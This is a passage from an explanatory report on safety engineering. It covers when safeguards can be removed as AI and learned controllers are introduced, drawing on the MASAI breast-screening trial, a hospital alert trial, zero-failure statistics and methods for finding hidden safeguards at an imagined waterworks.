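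The university's ethics board stopped the trial about six months into a planned seven because the alert had disrupted the treatment of four patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it preventively. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. Before the trial, the same board had been so sure the alert would help that it questioned whether withholding the alert from half the clinicians was ethical.

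The four patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. But the alert involved only 52 patients, so it disrupted treatment for one in 13. The trial counted prescriptions rather than bleeds, so it can't show whether the alert prevented more harm than it caused. The alert also became less effective after the first three months, although it still worked better than the phone calls.

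A hard stop is safe only if blocking the action is safe. Stopping a fuel pump is usually safe, but withholding an antibiotic from a critically ill patient is not. Strom told HCPLive in *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good* that hospitals should use hard-stop alerts "extremely judiciously". He gave the example of prescribing isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman.

### Replacing the second reader in breast screening

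In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites an analysis of earlier studies suggesting that the second reading finds 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women. Many countries have too few radiologists to keep up double reading easily. MASAI, the large Swedish trial in which AI support raised cancer detection, tested what happens when most women no longer get a second reading.

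A computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups after their images were taken. In one group, two radiologists read each examination. In the other, an AI program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they were told to look at the images before turning on the program's marks for suspicious areas.

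*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results, on cancers that appeared between screenings.

| | AI triage | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
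| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Cancers that appear between screenings are the most important result, because they include those that the readers missed. Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept at most 20 percent more of them with AI. The result was 12 percent fewer, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The trial therefore narrowly met its target. Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases" in *AI support in breast cancer screening*, but the difference, 82 cancers with AI and 93 without, could be due to chance.

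Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer cancers in the following two years. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have been found after those two years, if at all. Finding them early may still help, since most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

MASAI kept some second readings. Two radiologists still read the 3,800 examinations with a score of 10, which made up 7 percent of the AI group. Among the first 40,000 women in that group, examinations with this score accounted for 85 percent of the cancers found at screening. Another 342 examinations got the standard double reading because the software failed. Radiologists could also refer a difficult case to a meeting where two of them decided together, and they did this about as often in both groups.

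The second reading that most women lost was not fully independent, because the second radiologist in this region could see the first one's assessment. A screening programme whose second readers work without that information might lose more by dropping them. The trial also tested single reading together with triage, risk scores and marks, so it doesn't support adopting single reading without those features. A clinic with enough radiologists could instead keep both radiologists and add the software as a third reader, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes.

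### What the Swedish trial could have missed

Overall detection can improve while detection of one type of case gets worse. Screening found more cancers overall in the AI group but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 compared with 40), a type that can be hard to see on a mammogram. The difference may be due to chance, because even a trial of 100,000 women is too small to settle the question, and the true figure could be anywhere from about half as many to 23 percent more.

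All the examinations also used one make of mammography machine and one version of one AI program, Transpara 1.7, and the 16 radiologists, most of them experienced, worked at one centre. Version 2.1, with a changed algorithm and new training data, became available to clinics in December 2024, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The final results for version 1.7 appeared more than a year later, when many Swedish regions had already started to use AI in screening.

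Lång and colleagues planned for this problem by storing the trial's mammograms, so that researchers can run new versions of the program on them and compare the answers with the known outcomes. This test doesn't involve radiologists, so it would not detect whether they had come to rely on the program too much over time, which Lång and colleagues warn could happen.

### How many demands are enough

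A new surgical technique that has caused no serious complications in 100 operations could still have a complication rate of 3 percent. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a rule for such cases. If something has not happened in *n* cases, the 95 percent upper limit on its probability is about 3/*n*, as long as *n* is above 30.

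The rule comes from the chance that a safeguard works *n* times in a row. If the safeguard fails on a share *p* of demands, that chance is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p* this is close to e^(−*pn*), which falls to 5 percent when *pn* is about 3. So if *p* were higher than 3/*n*, the chance of no failures in *n* demands would be less than 5 percent.

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, list the number of demands that a system must handle without failure:

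| PFD to be shown | Demands for 95% confidence | Demands for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 30 | 46 |
| Below 0.01 | 300 | 460 |
| Below 0.001 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| Below 0.0001 | 30,000 | 46,000 |

A single failure raises the 3,000 to about 4,700.

A supplier who wants to replace the float switch with a model would need about 300 demands to show that the model is as reliable as the switch, which has a PFD of 0.01. If the controller fails once in ten years, one tank would take 3,000 years to produce that many, so the supplier has to create the demands, for example on a test tank filled with water.

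Running without faults shows much less. If a new learned controller has run the tank for two years without a fault, its true fault rate could, by the same rule, still be as high as 1.5 a year, 15 times the old controller's. Showing that it has no more than one fault in ten years would take 30 years without a fault on one tank, or one year on 30 tanks with the same equipment and deliveries. Somebody must also count each time the float switch stops the pump during the test, because otherwise the switch would hide the controller's faults, as the Therac-20's circuits hid its software bug.

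Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, says these statistics can be used only if such masked failures are counted, future inputs occur in the same proportions as past ones, and no hidden influence distorts the record. In one assessment, a developer insisted that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors jammed them.

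Suppliers sometimes argue that software is safe because it has run for years without failures. In *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, Loebl (2013) recalls reviewing a proposal to use existing software in new American nuclear reactors on the grounds that it had run for four or five decades without failures. Even if that was true, the regulator would need to know how many demands the software had faced and whether they resembled those in the new reactors.

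The rule also limits what MASAI can show. A kind of failure that never occurred among the 53,043 women in the AI group could still affect as many as one woman in about 17,700. In a programme that screens a million women a year, that would be up to 57 women.

Such limits are a poor way to rank safeguards. If neither of two devices has ever failed, one tested 3,000 times will look ten times better than one tested 300 times, although the only known difference is the amount of testing. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that multiplying these upper limits together makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 95 percent confidence level implies.

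### Three reasons that justify removal

An organisation has a good case for removing a safeguard if at least one of these is true:

- the hazard has gone
- another independent layer covers the hazard
- a trial has shown no unacceptable loss of protection

A hazard is gone if the harm can no longer happen, for instance because a tank that used to hold fuel now holds only rainwater. A learned controller that seldom overfills a fuel tank makes the harm less likely but doesn't remove the hazard. The owner also has to consider cleaning, repairs and start-up, when the plant may contain something else or work differently.

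A safeguard is safe to remove only if another independent layer can stop the same accident in time and the remaining layers together meet the target. With the small pump but no float switch, the example tank would overflow once in 1,000 years. Two switches with a combined PFD of 0.0006 reduce that to once in about 1.7 million years, and one switch with a PFD of 0.01 reduces it to once in 100,000 years. If the target is once in 100,000 years, an owner with two switches could remove one and roughly halve the false trips. Engineers should then test the remaining layer on the real system, because Citigroup's checks that were thought to be duplicates turned out to be connected to other checks that had no duplicate.

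Meeting a target may not satisfy a regulator. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, from HSE, explains that British law requires companies to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, which rules out "a less protected but significantly cheaper option". The tank's owner would therefore need a better reason to remove the safeguard than saving money, such as the danger of false trips.

American nuclear rules are more open to a small increase in risk, but they add other conditions. Apostolakis, in *Risk-Informed Changes to the Licensing Basis*, lists five tests for a change to a plant. The change must:

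- comply with the regulations
- keep several layers of defence
- keep the safety margins
- raise the risk only slightly, if at all
- be followed by monitoring

A later revision, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions*, expanded the guidance on layers of defence. Under these tests, a tiny calculated increase in risk does not by itself justify removing a layer.

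A trial is suitable when the harm is common enough to count and no single failure would be a disaster for many people. Screening already misses some cancers, so the Swedish researchers could compare the number missed in each group. A similar trial that removed the float switches from half the country's petrol tanks would risk explosions, so nobody could run it. For rare disasters, the owner has to show that the hazard has gone or that another layer of protection covers it.

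### Removing a safeguard in stages

Even with good evidence, an organisation can limit the damage from a mistake by removing the safeguard gradually:

1. Leave the safeguard working, and record each time it acts and what the new system was doing.
2. Test the new arrangement on artificial demands, away from live operation.
3. Take the safeguard out of use for a small share of cases or at one site, and set a limit in advance at which it comes back.
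4. Keep the equipment and the people who can use it until the new arrangement has handled enough real demands.
5. Repeat the tests when the model or the plant changes.

MASAI had a limit of this kind. Swedish screening normally found about five cancers per 1,000 women, and the researchers could have stopped the trial if the AI group's rate had been three or lower after the first 80,000 women joined. The rate was 6.1. They also tracked the share of women recalled for tests throughout the trial, because a fall could have been an early sign of missed cancers. Radiologists with two years' experience or less could not read mammograms alone.

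Monitoring has to continue after the removal, and a small random sample may not be enough. If a programme screened 100,000 women a year and gave 2 percent of them a second reading, the second readings would find about one extra cancer a year, too few to reveal a decline. Checking more of the examinations with scores of 8 and 9 would be more informative, because in the first part of the trial radiologists found 4.7 cancers per 1,000 women in that range, compared with 0.2 per 1,000 at lower scores.

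A hospital can bring back second readings only if it still has enough radiologists. If it cuts staff in the first year because there are fewer scans to read, in practice it can no longer reverse the removal.

### Redesign or loosen before deleting

The problem with a safeguard is often a fixable detail. The Philadelphia alert told clinicians ordering warfarin to stop the antibiotic. It described an exception for patients who urgently needed the antibiotic, but none for patients who urgently needed warfarin, and two of the four disrupted treatments involved warfarin. An alert that released one dose while a pharmacist reviewed the order might have prevented some of the delays, though it would need its own trial.

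A more recent pilot study, *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, tested alerts for errors in prescribing newer blood thinners. Incomplete data caused 16 false alerts out of 243. The team also found mistakes in how the alerts worked in two situations, but it quickly corrected those mistakes and kept the alerts.

A well-known way to reduce false trips is to install three float switches and stop the pump only when at least two of them trip. Suppose each switch has a PFD of 0.01 and trips falsely once in ten years, and 5 percent of both kinds of failure come from shared causes. With prompt repairs, false trips would stop the pump about once in 200 years instead of once in ten, and the combined PFD would be about 0.0008 instead of 0.01. However, the owner would have to test three switches instead of one.

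Loosening a limit is simpler, but it reduces the margin. Raising the float from 95 to 98 percent would reduce nuisance trips when the fuel sloshes. But the time between the trip level and the rim would fall from two and a half hours to one hour with the small pump, and from one hour to 24 minutes with the bigger pump. The lost time matters if the switch fails and a person has to stop the pump. A temporary change should have an end date, so that it doesn't go unreviewed for two years, as Citigroup's relaxed price control did.

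## How can hidden safeguards be found before the old system is switched off?

An organisation can test whether a safeguard is safe to remove only if it knows the safeguard exists. Hidden safeguards are missing from the safety file, so someone has to look for them in the equipment, the records and the daily work. The search has to come before the switchover, while people can still test the old equipment and watch the old jobs being done.

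An imaginary waterworks treats 100 cubic metres of river water an hour. A pump adds chlorine solution, and a fixed rule sets the pump's rate in proportion to the water flow. The normal dose is 1 milligram of chlorine per litre of water, which takes 1 litre of solution an hour. The company's upper limit for water leaving the works is 5 milligrams per litre. The pump draws from a 30-litre container called a day tank, which an operator refills every morning from a 2,000-litre bulk tank.

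The company wants a learned controller that adjusts the dose as the river water changes, using a chlorine sensor further down the pipe. The plan includes a pump five times as powerful, so that the controller can respond quickly, and automatic refilling, so that the operator need visit only once a week. The only safeguard against overdosing on the project's list of safety features is an alarm that sounds when the chlorine sensor reads too high.

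### Start from the harms

A team should start from the harms, because if it starts from the safety devices, it will find only what somebody has already called a safety device. At the waterworks, customers could get too much chlorine or too little, and the solution could leak. For each harm, the team assumes that the controller does the worst thing it can, and asks what would stop the harm today.

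The list has no independent safeguard against overdosing, because the alarm and the learned controller will use the same sensor. If the sensor reads too low, the controller will add more chlorine and the alarm will not sound. Yet the works has gone 20 years without a serious overdose. Either the old controller has never failed badly, or something not on the list has been preventing the harm.

The team needs people who run and repair the plant. OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a US workplace safety regulation, already requires hazard study teams at some chemical sites to include at least one employee with experience of the particular process being studied.

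### Read the drawings, the old code and the hazard studies

The waterworks' wiring diagram shows a relay, labelled "saves chemical", that cuts power to the dosing pump when the water stops flowing. The new design removes the relay and sends a digital flow signal to the controller. The diagram also shows a timer that used to cut the pump's power at night, when the works was closed.

Engineers should look in the old program for every line that caps a value, delays an action or blocks a command, whatever the reason in the comment beside it. Written records can also help. OSHA requires plants with more than set quantities of dangerous chemicals to keep records that include the largest quantity of chemical the process is meant to hold, safe limits for flows and pressures, and safety systems such as interlocks. A small waterworks may hold too little to be covered and so have no such records.

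Old hazard studies often mention protections that the study team took for granted. The process industry usually uses a *hazard and operability study*, or HAZOP, in which the team goes through the plant part by part and asks what would happen if a flow, level or pressure were too high, too low, absent or reversed. The team then notes the causes, the consequences and whatever protects against them.

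*System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, or STPA, starts from commands instead. Nancy Leveson of MIT, who co-wrote the Therac-25 investigation, developed it because accidents can happen when every part works as designed. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, describes four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw who or what controls each part of the system, and what information each controller receives.
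3. Find the commands that could be dangerous.
4. Work out what could lead a controller to give them.

At the waterworks, a HAZOP team would ask what happens if the water stops flowing. An STPA team would ask when running the dosing pump would be dangerous. One answer is when the water is still, because concentrated chlorine would collect in the pipe and move towards customers when the flow resumed.

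The upgrade makes this more likely, as the last step shows. In still water, fresh chlorine doesn't reach the sensor, and the chlorine already there slowly breaks down. The reading falls, so the learned controller keeps adding more. The old rule set the dose to zero as soon as the flow stopped, unless the flow meter failed. The relay that "saves chemical" will therefore matter much more after the upgrade.

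Researchers have also adapted the method to machine learning. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) presents a version called DeepSTPA for systems with learned components.

### What hazard studies find and miss

Leveson thinks the most useful comparison of the two methods comes from a fertiliser plant. An experienced HAZOP team studied the plant's carbon dioxide removal system before it started up and produced 436 actions. The team missed that a gas supply valve had to close when another part of the plant tripped, and this omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team that knew nothing of the fire found the problem with less than half the people and time.

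The result favours STPA, but it comes from a single plant where HAZOP was already known to have missed something, so HAZOP could not have outperformed STPA on that point. A fairer test would choose several plants at random and give both methods the same chance to miss something. Leveson also has an interest in the outcome, although she acknowledges that scientific comparisons in the process industry are only beginning.

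In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2016), 21 students analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They found more software safety requirements with STPA than with two older methods, but took longer. Whether STPA saves time may therefore depend on the analysts' experience.

The closest case to the waterworks is a small hydroponics installation with automated water treatment. *Comparison of STPA and Bow-tie Method Outcomes* (2019) compared STPA with a *bow-tie diagram*, which shows the barriers before and after an accident. The diagram had 22 barriers to prevent accidents and seven to limit the damage, while STPA produced 204 possible causes and 94 countermeasures. These totals aren't directly comparable, since one barrier can cover many causes. STPA also revealed several hazards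 with no visible link to any barrier. But finding hidden safeguards means identifying what stands between a danger and a harm, and a bow-tie diagram addresses that directly.

Two teams can also study the same system and produce very different lists of risks. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) reports two workshops on a London service for patients taking warfarin. Each workshop had five staff, with jobs matched between the groups, and both used the same facilitators and the same diagram of the work. One group used a what-if method and listed 61 risks in two hours. The other used a more detailed method, which examines how each step could fail, and listed 72 in six hours.

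Fewer than half the risks on each list appeared on the other, even counting partial matches. Of the 12 risks that the detailed workshop gave its highest rating, seven had no match at all on the what-if list.

The overlap between the two lists gives a rough estimate of how many risks both groups missed. The detailed workshop found about 37 percent of the risks on the what-if list. If it also found 37 percent of all the risks that exist, then its 72 risks imply a total of roughly 190, which is Potts and colleagues' estimate. The two lists together contained about 110, so about 80 risks would be on neither. This assumes that the groups searched independently, but they worked from the same diagram and probably missed some of the same risks, so the true total may be higher.

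The diagram covered only work that the service controlled. Earlier investigations had identified communication with family doctors and other services as a major danger, but participants in both workshops largely missed it.

Incident reports are another way to check for failures that a team has overlooked. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, studied two hospital teams that had tried to list everything that could go wrong with two antibiotics. The hospitals' staff had reported 22 relevant incidents in three years, and the teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13. Seven of the other nine were missed doses. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports that the local study at a British radiotherapy centre had not covered 13 of 38 incidents.

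The missed doses are a useful warning for the waterworks, because a team worried about too much chlorine can easily forget to ask what would happen if the controller added none.

Combining methods would help, but few organisations seem to do it. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* covered 62 studies, of which 49 used a single method and 12 used two. Two small groups searching separately for hidden safeguards would probably find more for the same effort than one large group.

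### Search the records

Records of trips, overrides, repairs and near misses are best searched by what happened, because staff may have filed the evidence under the wrong piece of equipment. Five years ago at the waterworks, the flow meter stuck while the water was off, and the old controller kept signalling the pump to add chlorine. The relay cut the pump's power. An electrician replaced the flow meter and logged a meter fault, so the relay's file has no record of the event.

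Near-miss reports also have gaps. *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a review of field research, includes a study of nurses who avoided reporting errors by redefining what counted as an error. An operator who corrects problems every week may see this as part of the job and never record it.

Checking new incident reports against an old hazard study can reveal problems the study missed. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* describes a pilot scheme in which a safety officer checked whether each reported problem was already in the clinic's risk assessment. The waterworks could take a few days to check ten years of repair records against its own hazard study in the same way.

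### Watch the work

The best-documented search for unofficial practices was in American hospitals that used barcodes to prevent medication errors. A nurse scans the drug and the patient's wristband, and a computer warns if they don't match. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied five hospitals and found 15 ways staff got around the system, with 31 probable causes.

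Some nurses scanned copies of patients' barcodes that they had stuck on door frames, carts or their own belts. Others took the scanner into the room and left the computer in the corridor, where they couldn't see its warnings. Most of the causes were ordinary, such as smudged labels, flat batteries and carts that didn't fit into the room. Koppel and colleagues stress that none of the workarounds was malicious and that some may have been good for patients.

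They used five sources of evidence and listed which ones had revealed each workaround:

| Source | Workarounds revealed, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Watching nurses at work | 13 |
| A hazard study by staff | 13 |
| Staff meetings | 10 |
| Interviews | 6 |
| Computer logs of overrides | 3 |

Observation and the hazard study each missed two of the 15, but together they covered them all. The five sources were not independent, because the researchers used findings from one to guide the others.

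The logs did worst even though they covered more than 300,000 doses. They recorded that nurses overrode the system for 10.3 percent of doses. But a nurse who scans a spare barcode on a door frame leaves a record of a correct scan, so a log can look perfect even when the safeguard has stopped working.

A Dutch team later measured how common workarounds were. Its observers in four hospitals did not reveal what they were studying, according to *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* reports that they saw at least one workaround in 3,633 of 5,793 drug administrations, or 63 percent. The barcode systems were still useful. In one year, staff at four of the hospitals in Koppel and colleagues' study apparently switched to a different drug or patient after 23,828 warnings.

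Before an upgrade, an observer looks for listed safeguards that people already bypass and unofficial habits that act as safeguards. At the waterworks, the instructions for the day tank cover only the refill, but the morning operator first dips a marked stick into it. The tank should have lost about 24 litres since the day before. If it is empty, the pump has been adding too much chlorine, and if it is nearly full, too little.

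Interviewers can ask operators what they check that isn't in the instructions, when they last had to step in, and which old feature they would miss most. Maintainers are worth asking separately because they know which parts keep wearing out. Recent retirees may remember why a feature is there.

### List the physical limits

Nobody switches a physical limit on or off, so people rarely mention it. The team has to go through the equipment and ask four questions:

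- Size: how much can this container hold?
- Speed: how fast can this pump, motor or valve act?
- Stock: how much material is within reach before someone has to fetch more?
- Delay: how long does it take for a mistake to reach a person?

A dosing pump pushes out a small amount of liquid with each stroke of a plunger. At its longest and fastest stroke, the old pump delivers 3 litres an hour, three times the normal rate. The resulting dose of 3 milligrams is unpleasant but below the company's limit of 5. No controller failure can make the old pump exceed that dose while the water is flowing normally. The day tank also limits how long the overdosing can last, because the pump empties it in ten hours at full speed.

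The company didn't choose either feature for safety. It bought a cheap pump and a container that an operator could fill without a ladder.

### Remove features one at a time in a simulator

A simulator can show what each feature contributes. The team makes the simulated controller fail, removes one feature, and compares the result with the original plant. If the team removes only one feature at a time, though, it can miss safeguards that back each other up.

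Suppose the controller runs the pump at full speed and nobody intervenes:

| Pump | Supply | Highest dose | Time until the supply runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Day tank | 3 mg per litre | 10 hours |
| Old | Automatic refill | 3 mg per litre | 28 days |
| New | Day tank | 15 mg per litre | 2 hours |
| New | Automatic refill | 15 mg per litre | 5½ days |

With the old pump, replacing the day tank never pushes the dose above 5 milligrams. An engineer who tested only that change would conclude that the tank had no effect on overdosing. With the new pump, the dose stays at three times the limit for two hours if the day tank is kept, and for more than five days if it is replaced. The project replaces both the pump and the tank, so the team has to test the two changes together.

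A team can test all 16 combinations of four features, but twenty features have more than a million. A practical compromise is to test each feature alone, then all 190 pairs, and finally the exact combination that the project will remove.

The simulator also has to include the physical limits, so these must be listed first. If the simulated tank never runs dry, for example, removing that limit will make no difference.

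### Log the new controller in shadow

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to test an AI system on equipment meant for testing, then on more realistic non-production systems, and only then in the live plant. Engineers can begin the last stage cautiously with shadow running, in which they log the new controller's commands without carrying them out and count how often an old safeguard would have had to act on them.

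The waterworks runs its learned controller in shadow for 90 days. During that time the water stops 12 times for filter cleaning, and nine of those times the learned controller still orders chlorine. The flow relay would have had to block those orders.

That is about 36 demands a year, compared with one in five years under the old rule. If the relay has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01, it would let chlorine into still water about once in three years instead of once in 500. The company clearly needs to keep the relay, but it also needs to fix the controller, for instance with a rule that sets the dose to zero when the flow stops.

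The controller never orders more than 30 litres in a day, so the day tank would not have run dry. The tank could still run dry on as many as 12 days a year, according to the rule of three for events that have not yet happened.

Shadow results can mislead because the new controller's commands have no effect. If it commands a higher chlorine dose and the reading doesn't rise, it may command a still higher one, which it would not do if the pump responded. The log can also miss problems that would build up from the controller's own earlier commands. Engineers should therefore replay the suspicious moments in the simulator, where the commands do take effect.

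### Put every safeguard in a register

The register brings the findings together, including safeguards that were already on the list:

| Safeguard | Hazard | Mechanism | Shared dependencies | Last test | Owner | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump's maximum stroke | Overdose | Limits flow to 3 litres an hour | None with the controller | None | Mechanical engineer | Replace with a mechanical stop on the new pump, at 4.5 litres an hour |
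| Day tank | Long overdose, large leak | Holds only 30 litres | None with the controller | Volume checked this year | Operations manager | Keep, and add a low-level alarm |
| Daily refill visit | Overdose, underdose, leak | Operator reads the level and looks around | None with the controller | None | Operations manager | Keep for a year, then review |
| Flow relay | Chlorine in still water | Cuts power to the pump | Pump's power supply | Six years ago | Electrical engineer | Keep, and fix the controller |
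| Chlorine alarm | Overdose | Warns the control room | Controller's chlorine sensor | Last month | Process engineer | Replace with an alarm on a second sensor |
| Night timer | Chlorine in still water | Cut power when the works closed | Pump's power supply | Bypassed for years | Electrical engineer | Remove, because the works now runs all night |

The plant can start using the learned controller, but automatic refilling has to wait. The mechanical stop lets the controller vary the dose more than the old pump did, while still keeping it below 5 milligrams. The day tank needs a low-level alarm because when it runs dry, the overdose ends but customers start to receive water without chlorine.

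An empty "last test" cell means nobody knows whether the safeguard works, so the team should test it before relying on it. To test the daily visit, the team could secretly change the level in the tank and see whether the operator reports it.

Some organisations would add a risk score to each row, commonly by multiplying marks out of ten for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. Shebl and colleagues point out that multiplying these marks is mathematically invalid because they are only rankings. A severity of 8 isn't twice as bad as a 4. Frequencies and PFDs are real quantities, so they can be multiplied if the layers are independent.

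A more useful extra column would record the assumptions each safeguard depends on. Leveson describes an explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands in 2014. Tests had shown that a catalyst did not react with a liquid used to warm up the reactors. The catalyst's composition changed over the years, but nobody repeated the tests. During a restart the two reacted, and the pressure rose too fast for the relief devices to control. The safety equipment worked as designed, but the design relied on an assumption that was no longer true.

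The amount of chlorine that the waterworks' mechanical stop allows depends on the strength of the chlorine solution. If the supplier switched to a solution 50% stronger, the same stop would allow almost 7 milligrams. The person who orders chemicals therefore needs to know about the stop.

### Make the register part of the approval

Most hazardous plants have a *management of change* procedure for working out what a proposed change will affect and who has to approve it. OSHA requires one at the chemical plants it covers. Before making a change, the employer has to consider the technical basis for it, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long it will last and who must authorise it. The employer also has to inform and train the affected workers before start-up.

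The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which it defines as one that "satisfies the design specification". This exemption can allow a company to remove a hidden safeguard without a review. Suppose the old specification asks for a pump that delivers at least 2 litres an hour. A new pump that delivers 15 satisfies it, so the company can install it without a review, even if the old pump's lower capacity was a safeguard. Adding a maximum flow rate to the specification would prevent this.

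An American standard for safety instrumented systems has a similar exemption for like-for-like replacements, according to the engineering book *Safety Instrumented Systems*. The requirement quoted in the book covers only changes to those systems, so it would not apply to a day tank or a refill visit.

Leveson writes that companies too often skip these review procedures or apply them without rigour, and that Shell did not follow its own procedures effectively at Moerdijk.

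The 2025 guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC recommends that owners inventory their AI components and other components that rely on them, but it doesn't recommend an inventory of the safeguards that the AI displaces. OSHA's rule comes closer because it requires a record of safety systems and a review of how a change affects safety, though it doesn't explicitly require companies to look for protections that nobody has recognised. A company that wants a register of displaced safeguards will probably have to require one in its own procedure, for example by refusing to approve the removal of any old equipment until the register is complete.

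### What the search will still miss

The studies of hazard methods counted risks and the hospital studies counted workarounds, but none of them counted hidden safeguards. The share of hidden safeguards that a search like this would find is therefore unknown. There is good reason to combine several sources, but the exact sequence of steps is an engineering judgement.

A company can roughly estimate how many safeguards are still hidden by having two groups search separately. If one finds nine safeguards, the other finds eight and six are on both lists, the estimated total is 9 × 8 ÷ 6, or 12. The groups have found 11 between them, so about one is missing. As with the warfarin workshops, the estimate will be too low if both groups tend to miss the same safeguards.

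One such blind spot is a danger that nobody involved has experienced. A 90-day shadow run starting in April would not include a frozen river, and a simulator contains only the conditions that somebody thought to add. A heater or spare valve that matters once in 30 winters could therefore look useless at every step of the search.

Hidden safeguards can also lie outside the project's boundary. Water from the invented works passes through a covered reservoir, which holds ten hours' supply, before it reaches customers. If the water mixed evenly, two hours of water at 15 milligrams would reach customers at less than 4. The reservoir belongs to another department, which plans to bypass it for cleaning next year and has no reason to tell the dosing team. Potts and colleagues recommend writing down issues that seem out of scope and reviewing them regularly. Here, the reservoir would get its own row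 in the register, with the other department as its owner.
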